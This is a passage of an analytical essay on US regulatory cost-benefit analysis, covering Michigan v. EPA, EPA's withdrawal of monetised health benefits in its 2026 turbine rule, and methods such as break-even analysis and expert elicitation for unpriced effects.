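In 1990 Congress told EPA to limit emissions of more than 180 toxic air pollutants from large industrial sources. It treated power stations separately because new rules against acid rain might reduce their toxic emissions anyway. EPA had to study the danger that would remain and regulate power stations if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary".

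EPA made that finding in 2000 and confirmed it in 2012, when it issued the limits. It reasoned that mercury and other toxics from power stations endangered health and the environment, that controls were available, and that other rules hadn't solved the problem. It decided that cost was irrelevant at this stage.

The limits would cost an estimated $9.6 billion a year. The benefits that EPA had priced from cutting the toxics themselves came to $4 million to $6 million a year, all from reducing mercury's effect on children's IQ. Total benefits exceeded the cost only because of the co-benefits.

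In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that it would not be rational to impose "billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" of benefits. EPA had argued that it could consider cost later, when it set the limits. Scalia compared this to buying a Ferrari without thinking about the price because you plan to think about it when choosing the sound system.

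Scalia also cited against EPA a concession by the government's lawyer that the agency would still call regulation appropriate if the pollution controls did more damage to health than the pollution. He counted any disadvantage of a rule as a "cost", including harm to health, so an agency that refuses to consider cost could overlook that harm too.

The Court couldn't uphold the rule based on its co-benefits because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time, and EPA had said that its finding didn't rest on the co-benefits. Scalia left open whether EPA could have counted them.

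He also wrote that EPA need not do a formal analysis "in which each advantage and disadvantage is assigned a monetary value", and that it could decide, within reason, how to account for cost.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that a rule would be unreasonable if EPA had given cost no thought, but she disagreed with the majority about when EPA had to consider it. EPA had to base its minimum limits on what the cleanest 12 per cent of similar plants already achieved, and those plants had presumably considered their costs. It grouped plants by fuel and technology so that none had to match a very different kind of plant, and it rejected stricter limits for nearly all of them as too expensive. It then did a full cost-benefit analysis. She also thought EPA couldn't have estimated the cost at the start, since it didn't yet know what the limits would be.

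Kagan answered Scalia's Ferrari analogy by comparing the EPA to a driver who decides to replace worn brake pads before checking prices, knowing there will be time to shop around. On the cleanest plants, Scalia replied that other laws might have forced them to cut emissions regardless of cost.

Kagan's view of the process seems more realistic, but the majority had a fair point about the minimum limits. Once EPA had made its finding, the Clean Air Act required it to impose those limits whatever they cost.

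### Did the blank decide the case?

Masur and Posner write that EPA's decision not to put a dollar figure on mercury's other harms was "fatal to the regulation". That claim seems too strong in one respect and too weak in another.

EPA lost because it had called cost irrelevant, and it would have lost on that ground even if it had put a high dollar value on the benefits of reducing mercury. It might have won with the same effects unquantified if it had compared the cost with the health harms in words.

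But the missing numbers did affect how the majority described the rule. Scalia acknowledged that EPA couldn't fully quantify the benefits of cutting toxics, yet his "few dollars" in benefits counted only the part with a dollar value, as did the $5 million he used in a later hypothetical. This reasoning treats the remaining benefits as zero, much as NHTSA had done with carbon.

### The mercury finding since 2015

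The appeals court left the limits in force while EPA reconsidered, and EPA has since changed its mind twice.

In 2016, under Obama, the EPA again found regulation appropriate and necessary, this time considering cost. Its main argument did not require a dollar value for the benefits of reducing mercury. The agency compared the cost with the industry's revenue, judged that power companies could afford it, and weighed it against health harms described in words. Its second argument was the cost-benefit analysis that included co-benefits. Opponents sued, but the court put the case on hold in 2017, after Trump took office, without ruling on whether the explanation was good enough.

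In 2020 EPA withdrew the finding but kept the limits. It compared the billions in costs with the $4 million to $6 million in priced benefits from cutting toxics, and gave the co-benefits little weight. It acknowledged that cutting toxics also had unpriced benefits but concluded that they weren't large enough to make up the difference.

That conclusion is easier to defend than the starting figure. The highest estimates in Rice and Hammitt's 2005 study, for IQ and heart disease together, come to about $5.2 billion a year. The study predates the 2012 limits and so doesn't measure their effect, but its estimates suggest that the benefits of cutting mercury might have been worth only about half of the $9.6 billion cost. The estimates are also about a thousand times the benefits EPA had priced, and they leave out the other toxic pollutants.

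In 2023, under Biden, EPA restored the finding. It gave more weight to harms without a dollar value, such as heart disease and the risks to people who fish for food, and concluded that the limits had cost much less than it had predicted.

EPA's conclusion changed each time the presidency did, while the estimated dollar benefit of cutting toxics stayed tiny compared with the cost. Justifying the decision in words left officials a lot of freedom. It isn't clear that a dollar value would have left them less, since the co-benefits had one throughout and EPA set them aside in 2020.

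EPA tightened the limits in 2024 and proposed in June 2025 to repeal the changes. Trump had already exempted dozens of coal-fired plants from the tighter limits for two years.

### How closely judges will look now

Both the majority and the dissent in the mercury case applied a doctrine called *Chevron*, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but questioned whether the doctrine was constitutional. The Supreme Court abandoned it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A judge would now decide independently whether a word like "appropriate" requires an agency to consider cost.

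Judges still defer to agencies on questions of fact and policy, and the Supreme Court has told them to defer more in at least one area. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned how far the environmental review of a Utah railway had to trace the effects of the oil it would carry. The justices said courts should give agencies substantial deference on what such a review covers. The case was about a different statute, so it may not affect cost-benefit analysis. But a judge who deferred as much on a regulatory impact analysis would be less likely than the Ninth Circuit was in 2008 to reject an agency's reason for leaving an effect without a number. EPA's 2026 rule on gas turbines, which puts no dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air, raises the question of whether courts will defer in this way.

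## What happens when an agency withdraws a number

Usually nobody knows how large an unquantified benefit is, but when an agency withdraws a published figure, the old figure gives at least a rough idea of what the analysis now leaves out. US agencies have withdrawn several such figures since 2017, mostly while loosening the rules the figures supported.

### Wetlands in 2017

In 2015, EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers issued a rule defining which streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. They estimated that it would bring benefits of $339 million to $572 million a year and cost $158 million to $465 million. In June 2017, under Trump, the agencies proposed to repeal it and published a new analysis. The estimated costs had hardly changed, at $162 million to $476 million, but the estimated benefits had fallen by 85 to 90 per cent, to between $34 million and $73 million.

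The agencies made most of this cut by moving the value of wetlands from the priced benefits to the unquantified ones. The 2015 figure came from surveys of what people would pay to protect wetlands, and the agencies thought those surveys were too old to rely on because public attitudes might have changed. Repealing a rule means losing its benefits, so with wetlands left out of the priced total, the repeal seemed to save far more than it lost.

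The surveys' age was a reasonable cause for doubt, but attitudes could have moved in either direction, so it justified widening the range rather than dropping the estimate. Counting even half of the earlier wetland value would have added about $150 million or more a year to the losses from repeal.

The new analysis can't be why the agencies reopened the rule, because Trump had ordered them to review it in February 2017, four months before the analysis came out. The smaller benefit figure gave them an economic argument for reopening the rule, which they were already doing.

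### The turbine limits EPA proposed in 2024

Combustion turbines burn gas to drive electricity generators in power stations and compressors on pipelines. Data centres are adding to the demand for them. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and PM2.5. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to base its limits for new turbines on the best proven way of cutting emissions, taking cost into account. EPA had last revised these limits in 2006.

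In November 2024, under Biden, EPA proposed stricter standards. For most turbines, it based them on selective catalytic reduction, in which the operator injects ammonia into the exhaust and a catalyst helps turn the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) estimated health benefits of either $195 million or $674 million over 2025 to 2032, depending on which studies are used to estimate deaths from ozone and fine particles.

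The economists had no time to model where the pollution would travel, so they multiplied the tons avoided by an average health benefit per ton. They had no average for turbines, so they used the one for industrial boilers, which have chimneys of similar height. To test this choice, they also tried the averages for power stations and gas pipelines, which gave results from 23 per cent lower to 11 per cent higher. A 2019 comparison had found that EPA's per-ton estimates for PM2.5 were within 30 per cent of full modelling in four scenarios and within 60 per cent in a fifth. Such methods did worse for nitrogen oxides than for some other pollutants.

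The rule would also have cost $166 million and caused some harm. Ammonia that escapes from the catalyst forms fine particles, and the equipment makes a turbine slightly less efficient, so it emits more carbon dioxide. EPA valued these harms at $88 million or $169 million. Monetised net benefits were therefore -$59 million on the lower estimate and $340 million on the higher one. Officials who wanted a weaker rule could have cited EPA's lower estimate.

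### The rule EPA issued in 2026

EPA finished the rule in January 2026, under Trump. *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) sets a limit based on catalytic reduction only for large new turbines that run at more than 45 per cent of capacity over a year. They may emit 5 parts per million when burning gas. Large, efficient turbines that run less may emit 25 parts per million, up from 15 under the 2006 rule. Hayden Hashimoto, an attorney quoted in Clean Air Task Force's *EPA's final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026), called the result "far weaker" than the proposal.

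| | 2024 proposal | 2026 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in nitrogen oxides in 2032 | 2,659 tons | 15 to 296 tons |
| Effect on industry, 2025–2032 | Cost of $166 million | Net saving of $34 million to $87 million |
| Priced health benefits | $195 million or $674 million | None |
| Priced harm from ammonia and carbon dioxide | $88 million or $169 million | None |
| Total shown to the public | Loss of $59 million or gain of $340 million | Gain of $34 million to $87 million |

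The dollar amounts aren't exactly comparable because EPA discounted the first set at 2 per cent and the second at 3 per cent. At a 7 per cent discount rate, the net saving falls to between $6 million and $27.5 million.

EPA couldn't say whether the final rule, which was meant to reduce nitrogen oxides, would do so in its first eight years, because it didn't know how many operators would use the looser limit. It estimated that the rule would cut emissions by about 765 tons in total by 2032 if operators installed two of the efficient turbines every five years, but add about 220 tons if they installed four.

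### "False precision"

EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) explains why the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone. EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that the uncertainty had grown as the air became cleaner. A national average per ton ignores whether a turbine stands near a city and how local weather affects what its exhaust turns into. EPA also wanted to examine whether it should value reductions in places that already meet the national air quality standards. It noted that fine particles and ozone had accounted for most of the dollar benefits of many rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants. EPA will not put a dollar value on either until it is confident enough in its modelling, and it gave no date.

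EPA still counts the tons of nitrogen oxides and describes the health effects of ozone and fine particles, including premature death. But it has withdrawn its estimates of how many people will fall ill or die, along with the dollar value of those effects. If EPA had doubted only the dollar value of avoiding a death, it could have kept its estimate of the deaths.

EPA answered its critics by saying that it can consider an effect without monetising it. That is correct in principle. But in its public fact sheet, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), EPA introduces a table as the rule's "net benefits" that contains only the costs of the stricter limits and the savings from the looser one. Readers who trust the label will take the health effects to be zero.

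The fullest reply is *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. They point out that EPA has published confidence intervals and tested alternative assumptions for decades, and that the National Academies and EPA's science advisers have repeatedly reviewed its methods. The 2024 turbine analysis supports them, since it gave two estimates and repeated the calculation with figures from two other industries.

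Resources for the Future replies that a national standard is a policy judgement about an adequate margin of safety, and that particles can still kill people in air that meets it. Reviews of the evidence have mostly found no safe threshold, and some recent studies suggest that each extra microgram does more damage at low concentrations than at high ones. EPA has some grounds for doubt, and had already said in 2024 that it was less confident about concentrations lower than most of those studied. But earlier analyses dealt with this uncertainty by showing how much of the benefit came from air that already met the standard, so that readers could leave that part out.

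The complaint about rules aimed at other pollutants doesn't fit the turbine rule well. Reducing ozone and fine particles is much of the reason for limiting nitrogen oxides, so in this case EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the main benefit.

EPA's case is weakest on costs. Resources for the Future complains that EPA spent six lines on cost uncertainty and didn't estimate its size. A larger inconsistency is that in 2026 EPA accepted substitute numbers for costs and savings but rejected them for health. It had no data on what better combustion controls would cost for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of catalytic reduction, said that this probably overstated the cost, and reported the total to three significant figures. For the savings, it guessed from seven large turbines built in the previous five years that operators would install two to four of the efficient type in each five-year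 period. In 2024, EPA had filled a gap in the benefits the same way, by using the average for boilers.

The 2024 analysis didn't examine cost uncertainty much either, and its main estimate compared a single cost figure with two benefit figures. EPA is right that the old health estimates were too uncertain to show whether the proposal was worth its cost. But an official who sees a loss of $59 million on one estimate and a gain of $340 million on another knows that the answer depends on which health studies are right, and the 2026 table doesn't show this.

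### The price of carbon

By then agencies had mostly stopped using another number, the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. On his first day back in office, Trump disbanded the group of agencies that maintained the government's shared estimate. In May 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-25-27, which tells agencies to assign a dollar value to greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and to do no more than the statute requires. OMB justified this, too, by citing the uncertainty of the estimates. The next month, EPA proposed repealing its carbon limits on power stations and gave no dollar value to the extra carbon dioxide.

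The two turbine analyses show the effect on a single rule. In 2024, EPA valued the extra carbon dioxide from catalytic reduction at roughly $12 million, while acknowledging that this left out some climate damage. In 2026 it put no price on carbon dioxide. Removing the price did not help the case for weaker limits, because the price had counted against the strict proposal and would have counted in favor of the final rule's looser limit, since efficient turbines burn less gas.

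### One turbine, with the old prices put back

The savings in the final rule come from the looser limit for large, efficient turbines. EPA compared each one with a less efficient turbine that emits 9 parts per million. It estimated that an efficient turbine saves about $1.8 million worth of gas a year and emits about 117 more tons of nitrogen oxides.

The 2024 analysis valued the 2,659 tons avoided in 2032 at $67 million or $230 million, which is about $25,000 or $87,000 per ton. Saving that much gas also avoids about 28,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which EPA valued at about $190 per tonne in its central 2023 estimate.

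| Yearly effect of one efficient turbine | Value | Priced by EPA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas saved | Gain of $1.8 million | Yes |
| 117 more tons of nitrogen oxides | Loss of $3 million or $10 million | No |
| 28,000 fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide | Gain of $5 million | No |

When only the gas is priced, the looser limit produces a gain. Adding the nitrogen oxides turns that into a loss under either health estimate. Adding the carbon dioxide as well produces a gain of about $4 million a year under the lower health estimate and a loss of about $3 million a year under the higher one, not counting the extra purchase price of roughly $10 million per turbine.

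These numbers are rough. The price per ton is based on boilers, and a turbine in a remote place would do less harm than one near a city. The calculation accepts EPA's assumption that the operator would otherwise have bought a less efficient turbine. Still, the two missing prices are each larger than the one EPA kept, and one favors the looser limit while the other counts against it, so nobody can tell from the published total whether the looser limit does more good than harm.

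EPA's tables also don't cover enough years to fill the gap. EPA counted thirty years of gas savings for each turbine but reported the extra nitrogen oxides only up to 2032, so multiplying the published tons by a price per ton would miss most of the pollution.

### Ten repeals for one new rule

Under Trump's ten-for-one order, Executive Order 14192, the savings from repealing existing rules must offset the cost of each new rule, as far as the law permits. Benefits don't count toward this offset, even when they have an accepted dollar value. For fiscal 2025, the total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". Trump's 2017 version of the order asked for two repeals per new rule.

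Suppose a safety rule costs $50 million a year and prevents 100 deaths. At $12 million per death avoided, close to the figure EPA has used recently, the benefit is $1.2 billion. Under the order, the rule counts as a $50 million cost, and the agency has to find $50 million of savings elsewhere. If the agency repeals the rule, it earns a $50 million credit, and the accounting leaves out the 100 deaths.

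Executive Order 12866 still requires agencies to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, which can conflict with the ten-for-one order. An agency can satisfy both orders by issuing rules that save money and describing the harm only in words, as EPA did in the turbine rule. EPA kept the numbers in its analysis that the ten-for-one order requires, although that doesn't prove it kept them because of the order.

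A total that leaves out forgone benefits can mislead. Resources for the Future studied rules that the first Trump administration considered for repeal, including a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas production. Repealing that rule looked worthwhile when judged only by the savings to industry, but it was a net loss once the researchers also counted the lost benefits.

### Later rules and the courts

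EPA has left out health benefits in other rules since January 2026. Milford gives two examples in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*. EPA proposed looser controls for plants that sterilise products with ethylene oxide, which causes cancer, and estimated the industry's savings but not the health benefits that would be lost. It also issued weaker standards for municipal waste combustors than it had proposed in 2024, again without estimating the benefits the public would lose.

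The steriliser proposal is weaker evidence of a change in practice. EPA rarely put a dollar value on the effects of toxic air pollutants before 2026 either, as Sinden's count showed, so it may have been continuing its earlier practice. The waste combustor rule is more similar to the turbine rule.

Milford, an environmental engineer who has served on EPA's Science Advisory Board, expects the same omission when EPA revisits the national standard for fine particles. The omitted benefits would be much larger than in the turbine rule. When EPA tightened the particle standard in 2024, it estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032. Milford also warns that the omission may hurt industry, because a full analysis can show that a proposed rule costs more than it is worth. The lower estimate for the 2024 turbine proposal showed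 costs exceeding benefits.

Challenges to the turbine rule had to be filed in the D.C. Circuit by 16 March 2026. No court seems to have decided yet whether EPA's reasons for dropping the health estimates are good enough. Challengers may find it hard to argue that the law requires a dollar value. EPA did report the tons of pollution, and it notes in the rule that the D.C. Circuit has said it must consider how much pollution a standard removes but has left it a lot of freedom in weighing this against cost.

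Challengers would do better to argue that EPA was inconsistent, an argument that helped defeat the fuel economy standard for light trucks. EPA rejected uncertain figures for health but relied on uncertain ones for turbine costs, and the agency itself has produced credible estimates of the missing benefit.

### Did the blank weaken the rule?

EPA dropped the benefit figure from the turbine rule and made the rule much weaker in the same year. But the same officials made both changes, and they had other reasons to want weaker limits. Trump had ordered agencies to cut regulatory costs, and EPA may have already decided to weaken the rule and dropped the figure because it would have made the change look bad. EPA might have weakened the rule just as much if it had kept the figure.

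EPA's published reasons for the looser limit are mostly technical. EPA set the old limit of 15 parts per million in 2006, before some large, efficient turbines existed, and those turbines can't meet it without catalytic reduction. An official could accept this argument without looking at the cost-benefit total. The old figures wouldn't have been much of an obstacle either, because the lower figure showed a net loss for the stricter proposal. EPA had set aside monetized benefits before, in its 2020 decision on mercury.

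The evidence shows that leaving the number out changed what EPA told the public, but not that restoring it would have restored the limits. The agency reported a gain for industry without having to say how much harm it was accepting in return. With a figure in the table, EPA would have had to defend the looser limit against its own estimate of the damage, as it had to with mercury.

According to Resources for the Future, EPA was still putting a dollar value on avoided deaths early in Trump's second term. A better test may be to compare the air rules it loosened while it still did this with those it loosened after it stopped. Both groups would come from the same administration, so a larger weakening in the second would be some evidence that the dollar value had been restraining officials. However, EPA may have dealt with the easiest rules first, which could distort the comparison.

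## Ways to keep unpriced effects in the decision

When EPA stopped putting a price on cleaner air in its turbine rule, it described the benefits in words alongside a dollar total. Analysts can also work out how large an unpriced effect would have to be to change the conclusion, set bounds on its value, or ask experts for an estimate. Congress can tell an agency to set a standard without adding up the benefits.

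### Break-even analysis

In the break-even analysis that Circular A-4 recommends, analysts leave the unpriced benefit *U* unknown. With costs *C* and priced benefits *B*, the rule is worth its cost if

*U* ≥ *C* − *B*

The strict version in the earlier three-option example costs $320 million a year and has priced benefits of $260 million, so its unpriced benefits must be worth at least $60 million a year for the rule to break even. Analysts usually divide that figure by the number of people, lakes or other things the rule would help, and officials judge whether the benefit to each is plausibly worth that much.

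A rule that passes this test is better than no rule, but a weaker version may be better still. The middle version cost 180 and had priced benefits of 190. Moving from the middle version to the strict one adds 140 in costs and 70 in priced benefits, so the strict one is the better choice only if its unpriced benefits are at least 70 higher. For any two options, the test is

*U*₂ − *U*₁ ≥ (*C*₂ − *C*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

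Suppose the unpriced benefits are 80 for the strict version and 30 for the middle one. The strict version passes the first test because 80 is more than 60, but its true net benefit is only 20 a year, compared with 40 for the middle version. An agency that ran only the first test would choose the worse rule.

Unpriced costs *V* increase the unpriced benefits *U* a rule needs to break even, because *U* − *V* must then reach *C* − *B*. Officials can easily forget these costs when they compare a rule's priced costs with its unpriced benefits.

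### Toilets, prisons and airports

In 2010 the US Justice Department required more clear space beside toilets in public buildings so that wheelchair users could move across from the side, which is the safest way and often lets them manage without help. The costs far exceeded the benefits the department could price, which did not include safety, independence or the avoidance of humiliation. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) reproduces the department's break-even calculation, which treated two kinds of room separately.

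| | Door swings outwards | Door swings inwards |
|---|---|---|
| Costs minus priced benefits | $454 million | $266.3 million |
| The same, per year over 54 years | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Uses per year by people with the relevant disabilities | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Break-even value per use | Just under 5 cents | About $2.20 |

Using a toilet safely and without help is almost certainly worth at least 5 cents to someone in a wheelchair. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it is worth $2.20, though many would say it is. A reader who saw only the two shortfalls would have thought the requirement not worth its cost in either case, and might have thought it worse for the outward-swinging doors.

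The department also used the method for its 2012 rules on prison rape, which cost $468.5 million a year. According to *Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014), it valued the forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. At those values, the rules would have to prevent about 1,510 or 980 rapes a year to justify their cost. Either number is less than 1 per cent of the total, which Sunstein gives as at least 160,000 a year.

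That result is persuasive, but it depends on a disputed price. Farber points out that the department's values imply that a person would accept an extra one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of being raped at work for about $4,000 more in pay, and he sees no particular reason to believe this. Heinzerling and Ackerman's complaint about artificial prices also applies, although a higher price would only make the rules easier to justify.

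Several commenters on the draft asked for stronger standards, since the proposed ones passed so easily. The department refused because it feared that some states would ignore stricter standards or take money from other vital work to meet them. Farber found no evidence for these fears and notes that a state that ignores a standard avoids its costs as well as losing its benefits. He thinks break-even analysis encouraged the department to see the choice as this rule or nothing. The second formula could have corrected that, but the department would have had to estimate how many more rapes a stricter version needed to prevent.

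The benefits of homeland security rules are harder to quantify because nobody can count the attacks they prevent. Sunstein describes a simplified case, closely based on actual practice, in which the Transportation Security Administration requires airport scanners that cost $900 million. The agency can't estimate the benefits, but it concludes that the scanners are justified because a single attack could cost far more than $900 million.

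Judging whether passenger scanners are worth their price requires some idea of the odds of an attack. If an attack would cost $90 billion, the scanners must lower the chance of one by a percentage point to be worth buying. They couldn't do that if the chance was only half a per cent to begin with. The scanners also produce images of passengers' bodies, and the loss of privacy is an unpriced cost.

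### What the method leaves to judgement

Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, wants agencies to use break-even analysis whenever they can't quantify benefits. He accepts that it works best when they know a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If a rule costs $200 million and its benefits are worth at least that much, the agency can go ahead without knowing anything more.

Otherwise, he suggests comparing the unpriced benefit with something that already has a price. Suppose a clean-water rule costs $200 million and modestly improves twenty small, little-used lakes. For the rule to break even, the improvement to each lake would have to be worth $10 million, which looks implausible because it is more than the $9 million that agencies then used as the value of a statistical life. If the rule greatly improved 200,000 lakes and rivers, each improvement would have to be worth only $1,000,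 and the case for the rule would be much stronger.

When agencies have neither a bound nor a comparison, Sunstein thinks the exercise is still useful because it identifies the missing information. He concedes that it won't always settle the matter, and that in rare cases officials may simply have to pick.

Farber doubts Sunstein's comparisons. People value a lake or an animal because of tourism, the animal's part in an ecosystem, or the knowledge that it exists, and these reasons have nothing to do with workers' pay for risky jobs. He compares Sunstein's method to weighing an apple and guessing whether the result is bigger than the color of an orange. A modest improvement in a large lake could easily be worth more than $9 million to a fishery alone.

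He also shows how much the answer depends on how the question is asked. Someone might agree to give up the price of one cigarette, about 25 cents, to keep a gallon of a harmful pollutant out of a lake. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, that answer makes stopping them worth $30,000 a day, or nearly $11 million a year. The same person might well have said no if asked whether a cleaner lake is worth more than a human life.

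*Unquantified Benefits*, a post on the law blog Legal Planet, gives another example. A project has $60 million in benefits and $55 million in costs, but will kill a thousand sea otters. The $5 million net benefit justifies the project unless the otters are worth at least $5,000 each. Spread over ten million people, that $5 million is 50 cents a person. People may reject a value of $5,000 per otter but accept paying 50 cents each to save them all.

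Farber would rather survey the public than rely on officials' instincts, since he sees no reason why an official's view of an otter's value should count for more than a bus driver's. Sunstein objects that people surveyed offer about the same sum however large the environmental problem is, a result he has called "astonishing and devastating." Some economists reply that careful survey design can limit such faults.

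Farber is right that without a lower bound on *U*, the formula gives a threshold but no way to tell whether the benefit reaches it. He also notes that Sunstein offers no experiments, and no later checks on agencies' rules, to show that break-even analysis leads to better decisions than a careful description would. But his objections don't apply equally to every case. In the toilet example, 5 cents seems low however you put the question, because the department had a good unit to divide by. The method is weakest for harms like dioxin's effects on wildlife, where analysts have nothing to count.

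Without a break-even analysis, readers can lack a specific figure to debate when officials rely on unpriced benefits to justify a rule. In 2014 the Transportation Department required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, at a cost of $546 million to $620 million, against priced benefits of $265 million to $396 million. It cited the danger to small children, the anguish of parents who run over their own child, the risk to old and disabled people, and easier parking, but did no formal break-even analysis. Sunstein puts the shortfall at $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions. If that is a yearly figure and Americans buy about 12 million new cars a year, the unpriced benefits would need to be worth roughly $17 a car to cover it.

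### Bounds and ranges

An agency that can't give a single figure may be able to give a range. If the whole range is above *C* − *B*, the rule is worth its cost, and if the whole range is below, it isn't. The decision is harder when *C* − *B* falls within the range. For example, a rule might cost $100 million and have benefits between $80 million and $300 million. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average benefit is $190 million and the chance of a loss is about 9 per cent. Most officials would accept that risk, but they would need to know more if the analysts thought the low values much more likely than the high ones.

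The social cost of carbon began as this sort of range. In 2010 the government published a range of about $6 to $66 a ton, with a central value of about $23, which it raised to about $36 in 2013. Sunstein says nobody regards these figures as final. But even the lowest is closer to the truth than assigning no value, as NHTSA did in its 2006 truck standards.

Farber worries that agencies will draw the range too narrowly. Agencies turn to break-even analysis because they can't make a reliable best guess, so he asks why anyone should trust their highest and lowest guesses. His examples of disasters that officials failed to anticipate include the use of airliners as weapons, the Gulf oil blowout and the reactor meltdown after a tsunami. An agency that has approved many similar projects without an accident may come to think the risk is negligible. Staff who disagree may keep quiet, and people generally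 would rather risk a large future loss than accept a sure cost now.

A small chance of a very large harm can decide whether a rule is worthwhile. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and none of its benefits have been priced. There is a 95 per cent chance that they are worth $40 million and a 5 per cent chance that they are worth $2 billion. The benefits will probably be less than the cost, so an official who considers only the likely outcome will reject the rule. But the average benefit is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 2,000 = $138 million, which is more than the cost. An analyst who trimmed the unlikely case off the top of the range would count only $40 million in benefits and wrongly reject the rule.

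### Experts and published guesses

One remedy Farber suggests is expert elicitation, a careful survey of specialists about how likely they think each level of harm is. For example, toxicologists who have no dose-response curve for kidney damage could still estimate the number of cases and say how sure they are. Experts from outside the agency are more likely to challenge assumptions shared within it. For a harm that nobody has studied, though, their answers may be little better than anyone else's guess. The survey also estimates only the likelihood and amount of harm, so someone still has to assign a monetary value.

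Masur and Posner would have agency staff guess the size of unquantified effects. In their example, a factory starts using a chemical that causes cancer in rats at huge doses, and some workers complain of headaches. Masks would cost $1 million. No study of people exists, so an economist at OIRA might put the benefit at zero. The agency could instead ask for estimates from an experienced safety official who suspects the chemical is harmful. She thinks that 100 workers will be exposed, that each has a 1 per cent chance of dying from it, and that half of them will get ten headaches a year and would pay $20 to avoid each one.

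- Deaths: 100 × 0.01 × $6 million = $6 million
- Headaches: 50 × 10 × $20 = $10,000

Based on these guesses, the masks are worth $6.01 million and easily pass. Masur and Posner call such a guess a prior, the term in Bayesian statistics for a belief held before seeing new evidence. Priors can also count against regulation. Masur and Posner think an official may reasonably doubt a single study linking a chemical to cancer if long experience has suggested that the chemical is harmless.

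One proposal would require agencies to publish their best guess at the value of an unpriced effect, state how confident they are in it, and review it after a set period, such as one or five years. For the school meals standards, the Agriculture Department would have had to estimate how many children would eat the new lunches, how much their diet and health would improve, and what the health improvement was worth. It could then survey schools and doctors, or give the new lunches to some children and not others, and correct its estimates. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) would track which agencies guess badly.

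A published guess also gives opponents something to attack. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission widened the definition of disability, it estimated that adjusting a job would cost employers $150 on average. Masur and Posner imagine that the commission had also guessed the adjustment was worth $1,000 to the worker. If employers later showed that workers valued it at only $50 or $100, the commission would have to admit that the rule failed.

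They call break-even analysis "idle" because an official who thinks the benefits exceed the threshold must already have an estimate in mind. That seems too harsh. In the chemical example, the masks break even if the chance of death is about 0.17 per cent. The official guessed 1 per cent, so anyone who distrusts her guess can see that she could have overestimated the risk about sixfold without changing the decision.

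Critics could object that an official who wants a rule will choose a guess that supports it. Masur and Posner accept that EPA might value a headache at $1,000 and another agency at a cent. They reply that officials rely on such beliefs anyway, that hiding them makes abuse easier, and that a prior that keeps changing with the president is evidence of politics. But their safeguard depends heavily on OIRA, which works for the same president as the agencies whose guesses it would check. EPA's reversals on mercury suggest that a review five years later might reflect an election as much as new evidence.

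Guessing is also only a stopgap if research can supply the figure. *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (Revesz, 2014) argues that the federal government has funded much of the research that quantified important kinds of benefit, and could do so again. Revesz, a law professor who later ran OIRA under Biden, welcomed break-even analysis unless it diverted attention and money from that research. He also worried that Congress would cut funding for social science. His warning about diversion applies to every method here, because an agency that can acceptably proceed without an estimate has less reason to fund one.

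### Marks in the summary table

The easiest remedy is to mark the gap where readers will see it. EPA does this by adding "+B" to the total, though Sinden found the symbol in only 13 of 45 analyses. It shows that the total is incomplete, but it looks the same whether the missing benefit is trivial or larger than everything in the table, so it doesn't help an official decide how much to allow for it. John Graham, the former OIRA head, has proposed star ratings, which could separate major effects from minor ones. But an agency rating the effects of its own rule would have a motive to be generous.

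In Chang and colleagues' experiments, people gave less weight to a description in words even when they could look up the number it stood for. A symbol such as "+B", which has no number to look up, will probably get even less weight, though nobody seems to have tested it on officials.

OMB's 2023 revision of Circular A-4 covered how agencies should report unquantified effects, and the invited peer reviewers mostly liked that part. The economist Glenn Blomquist, one of the reviewers, compares all nine reviews in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). Five reviewers commented on unquantified effects. Cary Coglianese wanted agencies to put them in the same summary table as the monetised effects, or very near it. Joseph Cordes liked the idea of a list because it makes analysts identify every effect, tangible or not, before they start measuring.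 Kenneth Gillingham mainly recommended pushing agencies harder to try to estimate a dollar value, or at least a physical quantity.

Joseph Aldy thought the guidance did a good job. Blomquist praised its sections on valuation methods but asked for care in valuing dignity, civil rights or indigenous cultures. He assumes from their silence that the other four reviewers were satisfied. They may have been, but they had also been asked about discount rates and the weighting of poorer people's gains, which were much more controversial. Their approval made little practical difference, since Trump soon revoked the revision.

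### When nobody can give the odds

Some outcomes are serious enough to matter even though nobody can put a reliable probability on them. Economists and decision theorists call this deep uncertainty. Farber has drafted wording on it for OMB's guidance, published in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*. An agency would have to:

- state that it can't quantify the likelihood with reasonable confidence
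- explain why the outcome matters to the rule
- summarise the credible scientific evidence
- evaluate the outcome using methods that scientists generally accept

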